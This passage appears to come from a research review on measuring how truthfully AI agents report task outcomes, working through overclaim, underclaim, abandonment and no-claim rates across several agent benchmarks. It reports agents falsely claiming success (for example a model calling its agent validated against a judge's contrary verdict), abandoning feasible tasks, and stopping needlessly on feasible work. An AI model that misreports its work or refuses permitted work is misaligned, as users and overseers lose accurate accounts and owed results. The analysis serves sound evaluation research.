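| AppWorld, designs that sometimes wrote "fail" | 23.9% | 29.2% | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| Desktop tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 31.3% | 44.9% | 1.43 | 1.79 |
| Mechanical parts, claim only after measurements | 77.6% | 96.0% | 1.24 | 7.0 |
| Mechanical parts, separate checker | 61.5% | 95.5% | 1.55 | 13.3 |
| Lean proofs, GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 99.3% | 1.20 | 30 |

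The two arrangements for mechanical parts with the highest precision differ by only half a point. In one, the agent had to see measurements of its final part before it could claim success. In the other, a second copy of the model checked the part and decided whether to claim success. The checker's likelihood ratio is almost twice as high, but a smaller share of the parts it judged passed, and these differences nearly cancel out in the precision. A user deciding whether to trust a finished part can treat the two as equal. A designer who wants the one that better separates good parts from bad should prefer the checker, although its ratio is based on only 4 overclaims and the other on 5.

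Ranking the rows by lift would be misleading. GPT-6 Astra has a lower lift than UI-TARS, even though its reports are almost perfect, because its lift cannot exceed 1.21.

The high ratios come from agents that could test their work before reporting. Astra could run Lean on its own proof, and its verifier was a stricter version of the same check, so Astra was mostly reporting a result it had already seen. On the desktop, the executor could inspect files and screenshots but had no comparable test of whether the result matched the user's request.

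Calculating the likelihood ratio requires the share of successes that the agent claimed, which neither the tau2-bench study nor OverclaimBench records. The ratio is also undefined for an agent with no overclaims. In *AutoformBench*, for example, Claude Opus 5 solved 211 tasks and reported every failure. Like precision, the ratio averages over claims that differ widely in reliability. In Kumar and colleagues' data, claims after short runs were right far more often than claims after long ones.

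### When the agent reports failure

If every attempt ends in a report, the same derivation gives the accuracy of declared failures:

Pr[not *pass* | not *d*] = (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*p*)

For declared failures, the natural comparison is the failure rate. The invented agent fails 40% of the time, and when it declares failure it is right 88% of the time. It declares failure after 55% of its failures and 5% of its successes, which gives a likelihood ratio of 11, compared with 2.1 for its success claims. Its reports of failure are therefore much stronger evidence than its reports of success.

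Real agents show the same asymmetry. Models falsely claimed success in 10 of the 2,969 final reports that Arnal and colleagues recorded, and they never reported a task as unsolved when the verifier accepted their proof. In AppWorld, the agents wrote "fail" for 454 attempts, all of which had failed.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builder's final report with the record of its work. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. In one, the model Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved, although a judge had told it one round earlier that no citations matched. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of one in ten. Checking a report against the record is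 also a weaker test than using a verifier, because a report could match the record even if the finished agent later failed its tests.

Declared failures have an advantage that success claims lack. An agent that reports failure usually stops working, which helps to make the report true.

The formula gives wrong results on OSWorld, where about 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, for example because they call for a feature that the application doesn't have. The verifier passes an agent that declares such a task infeasible, but the formula would count this correct report as an underclaim. It would give an accuracy of 0% for the 20 refusals by Kumar and colleagues' gate, all of which were correct. Agents can also pass impossible tasks without recognising them as impossible. *OSWorld* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, notes that some agents, such as Gemini-Pro working from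 screenshots alone, did so because they declared failure too readily. Researchers who use a benchmark with impossible tasks need to count those tasks separately.

### Whether capability makes agents less candid

Kumar and colleagues found that the weaker agent declared failure 142 times, while the stronger agent's executor never did in about 9,100 model calls. Of the executor's 64 false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle. The researchers conclude that greater capability improved the agent's work but "removed its willingness to report trouble".

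The executor's instructions are another possible explanation. They first told it to call "fail" as soon as it thought a task was infeasible, but later reserved "fail" for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection to the machine, and told it not to second-guess the gate. The gate let through seven impossible tasks. In four of them, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, the executor recognised in its reasoning that the task was infeasible but deferred to the gate. The gate used the same model and refused 20 tasks when instructed to give a verdict, so the model was still able and ready to report that a task could not be done.

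The other 57 false claims concerned possible tasks and violated the instructions, which told the executor to call "done" only after completing every milestone. But the prompt gave it no clear way to report that it had tried a possible task and failed, so the zero is weak evidence of what it would have done with a suitable option.

The weaker agent's count of 142 declared failures is also doubtful. Of its 361 attempts, 214 are counted as success claims and 142 as declared failures, which leaves only 5 without a report. But 147 attempts reached the 100-step limit, so at least 142 of those must also be counted as ending in a report. The agent is unlikely to have chosen to report on exactly its last step so many times. More probably, the count treats running out of steps as a declared failure, which would also explain why 214 and 147 add up to 361. In that case, the agent itself may have declared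 hardly any failures.

Other studies don't show models becoming steadily less candid as they improve. The nine models in *AutoformBench* worked in the same harness, and the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, reported 58 of its 60 failures. The weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, reported all 191 of its failures, but a difference of two reports is too small to indicate a trend. The AppWorld agents used much older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, yet they claimed success in 75.8% of the failed attempts that had a written status (67% to 89% across the four models). But the recent models that Smyth and colleagues tested on file reviews also gave misleading reports in most of their incomplete runs. Strong models can evidently report almost all of their failures on one kind of task and conceal most of them on another.

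Rodrigues and colleagues tested a related prediction, that stronger models would get much better at producing parts that build but not much better at avoiding silent failures. Among the parts that built and that agents had claimed as finished in one go, 31% and 37% were wrong for the two weaker models, compared with 10% and 8% for the two stronger ones. The prediction failed, but the result doesn't show that the stronger models were more likely to report their failures. These percentages are shares of claims, so they fall when the success rate rises, and the four models together claimed 55 of their 56 failures as finished.

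Under the rule that required measurements before a claim, the two weaker models claimed success on 3 of their 33 failures. The two stronger models had only 2 failures and claimed success on both. This fits Kumar and colleagues' pattern, though 2 failures are far too few to confirm it. The pattern could also arise without any change in willingness, if the stronger agents had already fixed the faults they noticed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running both desktop models in the same harness, with a "fail" option that explicitly covers feasible tasks the agent failed to complete. They would then check whether the stronger model had noticed the faults it didn't report.

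## Giving up on work that was done or could have been

An agent can give up wrongly in two ways. It can report finished work as unfinished, which is an underclaim and has its own cell in the two-by-two table. It can also abandon a task it could have completed, but the table does not separate these cases from the honest failures.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on 100 research tasks, describes a run that qwen3.7-max abandoned after four turns and about 65 seconds. The model had written a hypothesis but no experiment code, and nothing in the task prevented it from continuing. In its last message, it said it had completed the first stage and was "ready for your next instruction". This was accurate, so a reader who takes the message as a declared failure would find nothing false in it.

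An agent that stops early but reports the work as complete has made an overclaim, not a false give-up. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open. Reviewers who did not know the grades found that agents often reported these cases as complete.

### Two rates with different denominators

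The underclaim rate, *U* / (*S* + *U*), needs only the counts of underclaims and confirmed success claims. If some successful attempts end without any report, they belong in the denominator too. For abandonment, let *A* be the number of tasks the agent wrongly abandoned and *T* the number of feasible tasks it received:

Abandonment rate = *A* / *T*

Neither *A* nor *T* appears in the table. Suppose the 100 attempts in the invented example were at 100 different tasks, 10 of which were impossible, and the agent declared failure on all 10. This leaves 90 feasible tasks, with 12 honest failures among them. The table would be the same whether the agent could have completed none, 5 or all of those 12, but its abandonment rate would be 0%, 5.6% (5/90) or 13.3%, respectively.

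The two errors also have different consequences for the user. An underclaim may lead somebody to repeat finished work, so a customer could receive the same refund twice. After an abandonment, the work still needs doing, and another attempt might finish it.

### Underclaims on robot tasks

Lyu and colleagues counted underclaims and overclaims in their robot benchmark, CodeActionBench. Its 25 tasks for a two-armed robot include hanging a mug on a rack, stacking three bowls and opening a microwave. The agent receives camera images and feedback from the robot, but not the exact positions of objects. It moves the arms by calling functions or writing short Python programs. It ends each attempt with a "done" call, in which it reports whether it succeeded. A hidden verifier checks the final state of the scene or, in four tasks, whether a required event happened.

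The study covers nine configurations, each a model in a particular harness. Each configuration made 75 attempts, three at each task from the same starting scene. The table gives the results for the three most successful configurations.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified successes** | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Confirmed success claims | 54 | 36 | 30 |
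| Underclaims | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Verified failures** | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Overclaims | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Honest failures | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| **Underclaim rate** | 1.8% | 0% | 2.9% |
| **Overclaim rate** | 15.0% | 34.2% | 26.8% |

The denominators include the attempts without a claim, all of which hit a budget limit. Together, the nine configurations made 2 underclaims in 184 successes and 74 overclaims in 491 failures. Agents declared failure 74 times and were right 72 times. A user who receives a report of failure from one of these agents therefore has little reason to look for finished work. The same was true of the Lean proofs and the AppWorld tasks.

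The low underclaim rate is weaker evidence that the agents recognise success. An agent that doubts whether a mug is hanging securely can look again or adjust the mug instead of reporting failure. It then loses time, or it knocks down a mug that was hanging properly and turns a success into a failure. Neither outcome counts as an underclaim. The samples are also small, and zero underclaims in 37 successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

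The underclaim rate does not measure abandonment. Its denominator includes only completed tasks, so it excludes any task an agent stops working on because it looks difficult. An agent could abandon half of its feasible tasks and still have a true underclaim rate of zero if it claimed every success it had.

### Evidence that the agent could have finished

To find wrongly abandoned tasks, researchers need evidence from outside the attempt. They can use a label that marks the task as feasible, a success by the same agent on another try, or a run that resumes where the agent stopped.

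A feasibility label is the easiest to apply because each task needs only one label for all agents. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, call a task feasible if its requirements and the available environment allow a legitimate completion. They treat this separately from whether a given agent succeeds, so a task can be labeled feasible even if the agent that gave up on it could not have completed it.

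A label alone can't distinguish an agent that tries everything it knows, fails and admits it from one that quits at the first obstacle. Lyu and colleagues used successful expert runs to set reference positions for the robot, which suggests that all 25 of their tasks are feasible. If every honest failure on a feasible task counted as an abandonment, GPT-6 Astra's rate would be 14 out of 75 attempts, or 19%, which is better read as an upper limit.

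Repeated attempts give better evidence of what the agent itself can do. Astra solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once in three tries. Of its 66 attempts at those 22 tasks, 55 succeeded and 11 failed. Six of its 20 failures across all 25 tasks ended in an overclaim or without a claim. Even if all six were among these 11, Astra declared failure at least 5 times on tasks it solved on another try, and it could have done so as many as 11 times.

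The same calculation gives much wider ranges for Claude Opus 5. In the reference harness, 20 of its 38 failures were on tasks that it solved another time, and between 0 and 14 of these were declared failures. In Claude Code, 8 of its 41 failures were on such tasks, and between 0 and 8 of these were declared failures. Task-by-task reports would give the exact numbers.

One success doesn't prove that the agent could have succeeded in a different attempt, since it may have been lucky. The robot may also have pushed the mug out of reach before the agent gave up, in which case stopping was reasonable even though the task was feasible at the start. Repeated failure is only weak evidence that the agent couldn't have succeeded, since an agent that fails three times might succeed on the fourth.

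Some stops are right even though the agent could have done the work under better conditions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks in a fully specified version and in versions with missing or ambiguous information. An agent that stops to ask for a missing detail leaves the task incomplete, but guessing might be worse. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average success on the fully specified version. This assumes that the user would supply everything missing and that the agent would then perform as if it had had the information from the start.

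Resuming a run tests the decision to stop more directly, because the agent continues from the state in which it gave up. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) found that agents told to continue on a security benchmark made further verified progress, sometimes on goals they had judged impossible. This kind of evidence assumes that the extra time and the instruction to continue do not change what the agent is allowed to do or willing to try.

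Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models long operations tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented rule. Inducing the agents to persist raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate returned to roughly its earlier level only when the simulated user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. A verifier that checks only whether the work is finished would count some of these violations as successes, and would count an agent that stopped to obey the rule as having wrongly given up.

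The wording of the instruction also matters, because an agent might take "keep going" as permission to ignore an obstacle. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the harness sends a stopped agent back to work up to six times. Each message begins with a notice that it is automated and not from the user, and the system prompt explains this notice in advance. Researchers who measure abandonment with resumed runs need a similar precaution, and a verifier that checks whether the agent followed the rules as well as the result.

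### Tests with impossible tasks

An agent that never gives up will waste effort on tasks it cannot do, or claim to have done them. Researchers have therefore mixed impossible tasks with feasible ones since the early web-agent benchmarks. *WebArena* (2023) contains 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including some tasks that have no solution. One is to find a shop's contact number, which the site does not provide.

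The instructions in *WebArena* told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrongly called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. The researchers then removed the instruction and ran the model again.

| GPT-4's instructions | Success on feasible tasks | Success on impossible tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if the task seems impossible | 8.63% | 77.78% | 11.70% |
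| No such instruction | 13.02% | 44.44% | 14.41% |

One sentence in the prompt thus moved the two error rates in opposite directions. The table also shows that the rate of wrongful abandonment depends heavily on how it is judged. GPT-4 gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks, and the feasibility labels count all of these as errors. Yet its success rate on feasible tasks was only 4.4 percentage points higher without the instruction, which suggests that it would have failed most of the abandoned tasks anyway. This comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 sometimes still declared tasks impossible without the instruction.

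More recent work has concentrated on the opposite error, in which the agent continues with an impossible task. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built a pipeline called FeasiGen that makes feasible tasks impossible by removing the tools they depend on. It works in three steps:

1. It collects tasks in which the agent can use only a fixed list of tools.
2. Three models attempt each task, and the pipeline finds the tools that appear in all of their successful runs.
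3. It removes those shared tools from the list and leaves the request unchanged.

For example, if every successful run called the payment tool, the agent receives the same payment request but no longer has that tool. FeasiGen produced 1,036 such tasks from four datasets. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In 8 of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job. In one case, the pipeline removed a dictionary but left a search engine.

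Cheng and colleagues told each agent to judge first whether the available tools were sufficient and to reply with "STOP" and a reason if they were not. The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which the agent went ahead:

False continue rate = Pr[*continue* | *impossible*]

The rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B across nine models, with the four datasets weighted equally. Pooling all the tasks gives 21.5% and 65.4%. Wrong labels can explain only a few percentage points of either figure, since about 5% of the sampled tasks were still feasible.

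An agent can make a false continue without overclaiming. It may try to work around the missing tool, fail and admit it, which is an honest failure. It may also answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases they had classed as correct completions despite the missing tools, and in 91 the model had called none of the required tools. They suspect that models had seen the benchmark answers in training. However, their published counts of correct completions are identical to their counts of all false continues, so the share of correct answers is unclear.

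### Why a test needs both errors

Cheng and colleagues did not report a separate rate of false stops on feasible tasks. They reported each model's success rate on the original tasks, but needless stops and failed attempts both lower that rate. The two models with the lowest false continue rates, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also had the lowest success rates, at 51.1% and 50.1%. The other seven models succeeded on 56.5% to 59.6% of the tasks.

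Cheng and colleagues interpret GPT-5.5's results as a sign that it is better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones, but a model that stops too readily on both kinds of task would produce a similar pattern. The false-stop rate would distinguish between these explanations.

An agent that answers "STOP" to every request has a false continue rate of 0%, the best possible score, and completes no work. Cheng and colleagues partly address this with a joint score, the share of all tasks on which the agent either stops correctly or succeeds. But this score depends on how many impossible tasks the test contains. For tau-bench, one of the four datasets, they combined 107 impossible tasks with 165 feasible ones, so an agent that always stops would score 107/272, or 39.3%. The best of the nine models, GPT-5.5, scored 37.1%.

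The same gap affects the study's best result. Cheng and colleagues split the work between a planner, which judges the task and sets out the steps, and an executor, which carries them out. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the false continue rate fell to 2.6%. But they tested these pairs only on the impossible tasks, so the planner may have become much better at noticing missing tools, or it may have rejected almost everything.

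One solution is to test each agent on matched pairs of tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 263 pairs in which the agent should complete one task and, for the other, refuse or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

An agent that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero under this rule. If an agent acts at random with probability *p*, it gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Liu and colleagues treat an action as part of the answer, so an agent gets no credit for admitting failure after it has acted. In one of their examples, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook cancels it before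 discovering that no suitable replacement exists. It reports the failure honestly, but the traveller has no flight.

Researchers can also report the two errors separately. The gate in Kumar and colleagues' desktop pipeline missed 7 of the 27 impossible tasks (26%) and refused none of the 334 feasible ones. It did far better on feasible tasks than GPT-4 did in *WebArena*, although the two studies used different tasks and the gate could examine the machine before deciding. But the executor made 57 false claims on feasible tasks, so a system with no false give-ups can still make many overclaims.

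Correct refusals can also inflate the pipeline's underclaim rate. The pipeline made no success claim for 23 of its successes. Counting all 23 as underclaims would give a rate of 7.9%, but they probably include the gate's 20 correct refusals. If so, excluding the refusals leaves at most 3 underclaims in 270 successes, or 1.1%.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues found that success on feasible tasks is a poor substitute for a direct count of false stops. They ran two searches for better harnesses for GPT-5.5, using blocked versions of ordinary tasks, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had existed. One search rewarded harnesses only for stopping correctly on blocked tasks, while the other also rewarded them for solving feasible ones.

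On new retail tasks, the harness chosen only for stopping solved 9 of the 32 that were feasible, compared with 19 before the search. The harness chosen for both goals also solved 19. The published chart shows no false abstentions on these 32 tasks for either harness, so the first harness's additional failures must have had a cause other than giving up too often.

On feasible command-line tasks, the harness chosen only for stopping solved 55.6% and wrongly abstained on 4.4%, while the harness chosen for both goals solved 63.7% and wrongly abstained on 0.7%. The 3.7-percentage-point difference in wrong abstentions is less than half the 8.1-point difference in success.

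## Attempts that end without a claim

Some attempts end before the agent reports anything. The agent may run out of time or steps, a command may hang, a content filter may cut the model off, or the agent may finish its work without writing a report. The agent may also refuse the task on policy grounds, so we don't know whether it could have completed it. None of these endings fit in the two-by-two table, and how researchers handle them can change an overclaim rate by tens of percentage points.

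### A third column

The table below shows the reports in columns and expands the original 100 attempts with 25 invented ones that end without a claim. The verifier can still judge those 25.

| | Success claim | Declared failure | No claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier passes** | 57 | 3 | 5 | 65 |
| **Verifier fails** | 18 | 22 | 20 | 60 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 25 | 125 |

Researchers can drop the third column, merge it with the declared failures because the agent never said "done", or keep it separate.

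| Rate | Drop | Count as "not done" | Keep separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Claim rate | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Overclaim rate | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Joint overclaim rate | 18% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Claim precision | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy of declared failures | 88% | 84% | 88% |
| Underclaim rate | 5% | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Claim precision stays the same because it uses only success claims. Merging the columns more than doubles the underclaim rate because it counts five attempts that passed without a claim as ones the agent said it had not finished.

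The overclaim rate falls from 45% to 30% as soon as the silent failures enter the denominator. If *Y* is the number of failures without a claim, then

*O* / (*O* + *H* + *Y*) = *O* / (*O* + *H*) × (*O* + *H*) / (*O* + *H* + *Y*) = 0.45 × 40/60 = 0.30

The second factor is the share of failures that ended in a report. An agent that runs out of time more often therefore gets a lower overclaim rate, even if it reports its other failures as before.

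Both figures are correct. The 30% is the share of all failures that the agent reported to the user as successes, while the 45% is the share among only those failures where the agent made a report. The 45% would also predict what the agent would do with more time, but only if the silent failures resemble the ones with a report. That is doubtful, because attempts that run out of time tend to be longer and more difficult.

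Without that assumption, the counts still bound the overclaim rate. It would be 18/60 (30%) if the agent had admitted all 20 silent failures, and 38/60 (63%) if it had claimed success on all of them.

### AppWorld's missing statuses

Advani reports that 75.8% of failures in AppWorld were false successes, based on 8,190 attempts by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek Coder. These are 2024-generation models, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. Each model ran in four agent designs, which are named here as in the data.

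| Agent design | Wrote "success" | Wrote "fail" | Wrote no status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| react | 1,503 | 0 | 837 | 2,340 |
| plan_exec | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 | 2,340 |
| full_code_refl | 1,224 | 293 | 823 | 2,340 |
| ipfuncall | 790 | 161 | 219 | 1,170 |
| **All** | 4,616 | 454 | 3,120 | 8,190 |

Advani excluded the two designs that never wrote "fail" and all 3,120 attempts without a status. About two-thirds of those attempts came from the two excluded designs, and the other 1,042 came from the two remaining designs. That left 1,879 failures with a status, of which 1,425 were overclaims.

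The two exclusions push the rate in opposite directions. Excluding the designs that always wrote "success" lowers it, because every one of their failures with a status is an overclaim. Excluding the silent attempts raises it or leaves it unchanged, because none of them contains a claim.

Advani says that in the silent attempts, the agent stopped partway through the task. If all 1,042 failed, the two designs had 2,921 failures, and 48.8% of them ended in a false claim of success. If the agents had been required to report on those attempts too, the rate could have been anywhere from 48.8%, if they admitted every failure, to 84.5%, if they admitted none. If some of the silent attempts passed, both ends of that range would be closer to 75.8%.

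Across all four designs, the share of failures that ended in an overclaim could be as low as 28.5% or as high as 89.9%, because the study does not report how many of the 2,602 success claims by react and plan_exec were false. The low figure requires every one of those claims to be true, which is hard to believe when the other two designs were right only 29% of the time. If react and plan_exec were right as often as the other two, the range narrows to between 48% and 88%, depending on how many attempts without a claim passed. AppWorld's public results include a score for every attempt, so another researcher could remove this part of the uncertainty.

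The joint overclaim rate does not depend on the scores of the silent attempts. The two designs that sometimes wrote "fail" made 1,425 overclaims in 3,510 attempts, or 40.6%.

Missing statuses also affect comparisons within the study. Among failures with a status, full_code_refl and ipfuncall have similar overclaim rates, about 75% and 77%. But full_code_refl wrote no status in 35% of its attempts, compared with 19% for ipfuncall. If all the attempts without a status failed, the overclaim rates fall to 44% and 59%.

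The same caution applies to Advani's comparison of difficulty levels. Overclaims made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that overclaimed made an average of 23 calls to the apps, against 37 for those that admitted failure, which suggests that they claimed success after a brief look. On hard tasks, they made more calls than the agents that admitted failure, 51 against 34. Advani does not break down the silent attempts by difficulty. If they were concentrated among the hard tasks, counting them would make the decline in the overclaims' share steeper.

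### Budget limits on robot tasks

In CodeActionBench, the robot benchmark, Lyu and colleagues found that agents made no claim in 345 of 491 failures across all nine configurations. The agents overclaimed on 74 failures, which is 15% of all failures but 51% of those with a claim. Only 9 of the 354 attempts without a claim had succeeded, so a missing claim was a strong sign of failure.

An agent can look more reliable than it is when most of its attempts end without a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made one overclaim in 75 attempts, fewer than any other configuration (GPT-6 Astra made three). But it made a claim in only five attempts, and one of those claims was false. Of the other 70 attempts, 69 hit a budget limit, and in the remaining one it called "done" without filling in the success field.

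Restricting the rates to attempts that ended in a "done" call gives a different picture of the two Claude Opus 5 configurations.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a claim | 3 of 75 | 12 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| Success rate, all attempts | 73.3% | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Success rate, "done" calls only | 76.4% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
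| Overclaim rate, all failures | 15.0% | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| Overclaim rate, "done" calls only | 17.6% | 48.1% | 47.8% |
| Overclaim rate if every silent failure had been a success claim | 30.0% | 63.2% | 70.7% |

Across all failures, Opus 5's overclaiming rate was 7.4 percentage points lower in Claude Code than in the reference harness. Among failures that ended in a "done" call, it was only 0.3 points lower. Claude Code's apparent advantage came almost entirely from the 18 failures in which the agent ran out of budget before it could report an outcome.

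The success rates do change order when the silent attempts are dropped. Opus 5 completed more tasks in the reference harness, but among attempts with a "done" call, its success rate was very slightly higher in Claude Code. Dropping the silent attempts removed 18 failures and 3 successes from Claude Code's record, compared with 11 failures and 1 success from the reference harness's.

The last row of the table shows that the two agents' order by overclaim rate could also reverse if both had always been able to report. Even if Astra had claimed success on all three of its silent failures, its rate would be 30.0%, still below the lowest possible rate for Opus 5 in the reference harness, though slightly above the lowest possible rate for Opus 5 in Claude Code.

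How often an agent runs out of budget depends partly on whether the budget limits tool calls or simulated time. A program that combines several robot operations saves tool calls, but the movements still take simulated time. The four configurations that relied most on programs hit the tool-call limit in 19 of 300 attempts, and the other five hit it in 212 of 375. If only time had been limited, many of those 212 attempts might have ended in a claim, true or false.

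### Reports from failed command-line tasks

*Finding the Right Fit* examines every failure by the model Kimi K3, running in the openJiuwen harness, on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The agent failed 45 of the tasks but wrote a final report in only 35 of those failures, claiming success each time.

The overclaim rate is therefore 100% of the failures with a report, or 78% of all failures. If the other ten attempts had also ended in reports, the rate would have been somewhere from 78% to 100%. Even 78% supports the study's conclusion that the agent's own final check was unreliable. The choice of denominator would matter more in a comparison with another agent, because an agent that ended all 45 failed attempts with a report and admitted failure in ten of them would also have a rate of 78%.

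The number of silent attempts depends heavily on the harness. OpenHands, another harness in the study, stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way across the benchmarks, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeating an edit command without its required content. A third harness, PI, sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks hung on a command that never returned. Errors in the provider's data stream also cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI.

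An agent stopped in these ways makes fewer false claims, but only because it makes fewer claims. *Finding the Right Fit* attributes the stream errors and stalls to the harness's resilience, not to the model. Likewise, if the harness loses the connection before the last message, we can't tell from the missing report how candid the model would have been.

### Refusals and step limits on the desktop

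An attempt that ends without a success claim may also include a correct report. In Kumar and colleagues' desktop pipeline, 23 successes had no success claim, and 20 of these were correct refusals of impossible tasks. This is an inference from the published counts. Each of the gate's 20 refusals ended the attempt in its first step, before the executor existed, so nothing could have called "done". The 71 failures were 64 false success claims, 6 attempts that reached the step limit and 1 that a content filter stopped. None of these was a refusal, so the refusals must be among the successes without a claim.

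The other three successes were no-claim endings, not underclaims, because the executor never called "fail". The pipeline thus made no underclaims at all, and the 30 attempts without a success claim divide into two very different groups:

| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gate declared the task impossible | 20 | 0 |
| No report | 3 | 7 |

Of the 30 attempts that ended without a success claim, 23 passed, but 20 of those were refusals. Of the other 10, 7 failed, compared with 20% of the pipeline's attempts overall. Ten attempts are few, but they suggest that, as with the robots, a missing claim is a sign of failure when the agent hasn't refused.

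An agent that reaches the step limit without making a claim may be stuck or may still be making progress. Kumar and colleagues reviewed the six failures that reached the limit and found that the agent was caught in a loop in four of them, including three where it kept reopening the same spreadsheet wizard. In the other two, the agent was still making progress and might have finished, or claimed to have finished, with more steps. Such claims would probably have been less reliable than average, since the pipeline's success claims were right 88% of the time when they came within ten steps and 41% of the time after more than fifty.

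The gate also failed to reach a decision on 14 tasks within its limit of 20 turns, and the pipeline recorded these as "feasible" by default. Some of the seven impossible tasks that it let through may therefore reflect this default rather than a wrong decision.

For the weaker agent, UI-TARS, how silent attempts are classified affects one of the study's main contrasts. Most of the 142 attempts recorded as declared failures probably ran out of steps, since the agent's 214 success claims and 147 step-limit endings already account for all 361 attempts. Kumar and colleagues write that a weak agent "grinds until the budget stops it", which fits this reading.

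UI-TARS succeeded in 17 attempts without claiming success, but only 15 of the attempts that reached the limit passed. If both counts use the same pass mark, at least two successful attempts ended before the limit without a success claim, and the agent may have declared failure in those.

The overclaim rate among failures with a report depends almost entirely on whether the 142 declared failures were real declarations or step-limit endings. If they were real declarations, UI-TARS claimed success on about 48% of the failures for which it made a report. If nearly all were step-limit endings, the figure is close to 100%, the same as for the stronger agent. The rate over all 248 failures is 47.6% in either case, because the denominator includes failures whether the agent admitted them or ran out of steps. This is well below the stronger agent's 90.1%, but it no longer shows that UI-TARS was more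 willing to admit failure, since it may only have had less opportunity to claim success.

### Missing verdicts and refused tasks

The same problem arises when one agent reports on another's work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) splits each task among three agents. One reads the requirements and plans, one edits the files, and one reviews the result and writes a pass-or-fail verdict to a file. A script then grades the work independently. The reviewer's false approvals are not strictly overclaims, because it did not do the work itself, but the metrics are calculated the same way.

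In an experiment with 27 combinations of models, 25 tasks and three repetitions, the reviewer gave a verdict in 1,083 of 2,025 runs and none in the other 942 (47%). Kim and colleagues report that reviewers approved 49.4% of the work that failed the script's checks, or 22.3% if missing verdicts are counted as not approving.

Both percentages fit 384 false approvals. The higher one is their share of the roughly 777 failed submissions that received a verdict, and the lower one also includes the 942 without a verdict in the denominator. If the reviewers had approved all 942, the rate would have been 77%. With almost half the verdicts missing, the data are compatible with reviewers approving anywhere from about a fifth to more than three-quarters of bad work.

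Kim and colleagues sensibly treat 49.4% as an estimate of verdict quality and 22.3% as a conservative estimate for the whole system, since a reviewer that returns nothing has also failed. But the lower figure shouldn't reassure anyone who plans to fix the missing verdicts, because the repaired reviewers would approve some of the bad work for which they now return no verdict.

A missing report can also change the recorded outcome it is meant to predict. TeamBench's default grader fails a run if any check fails, and one check is whether the agent wrote a valid verdict file. When a single agent does the whole task, it uses that file to confirm that its own work is complete. Several leading models regularly failed to write the file even when their work passed every other check. The default rule would have recorded these successes as failures. Kim and colleagues count such runs as passes and also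 keep the grader's original verdict, so that the presence of a report does not determine whether the work succeeded.

Refusals can change a ranking just as much. In OverclaimBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five file reviews, and Smyth and colleagues found explicit overclaims in 22 of its 40 remaining runs. This joint rate of 55% is the highest of the twelve models. Counting the 60 refused runs would lower it to 22%, the second lowest.

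Neither number gives a fair comparison, because the 55% comes from only two kinds of review and the 22% counts reviews Gemini never began in its favor. A refusal does not mislead the user about the work, but it also does not show that the model would have described the work honestly. The refusals belong in the third column, so that readers can see they make up 60 of the 100 runs.

### One task list, every ending counted

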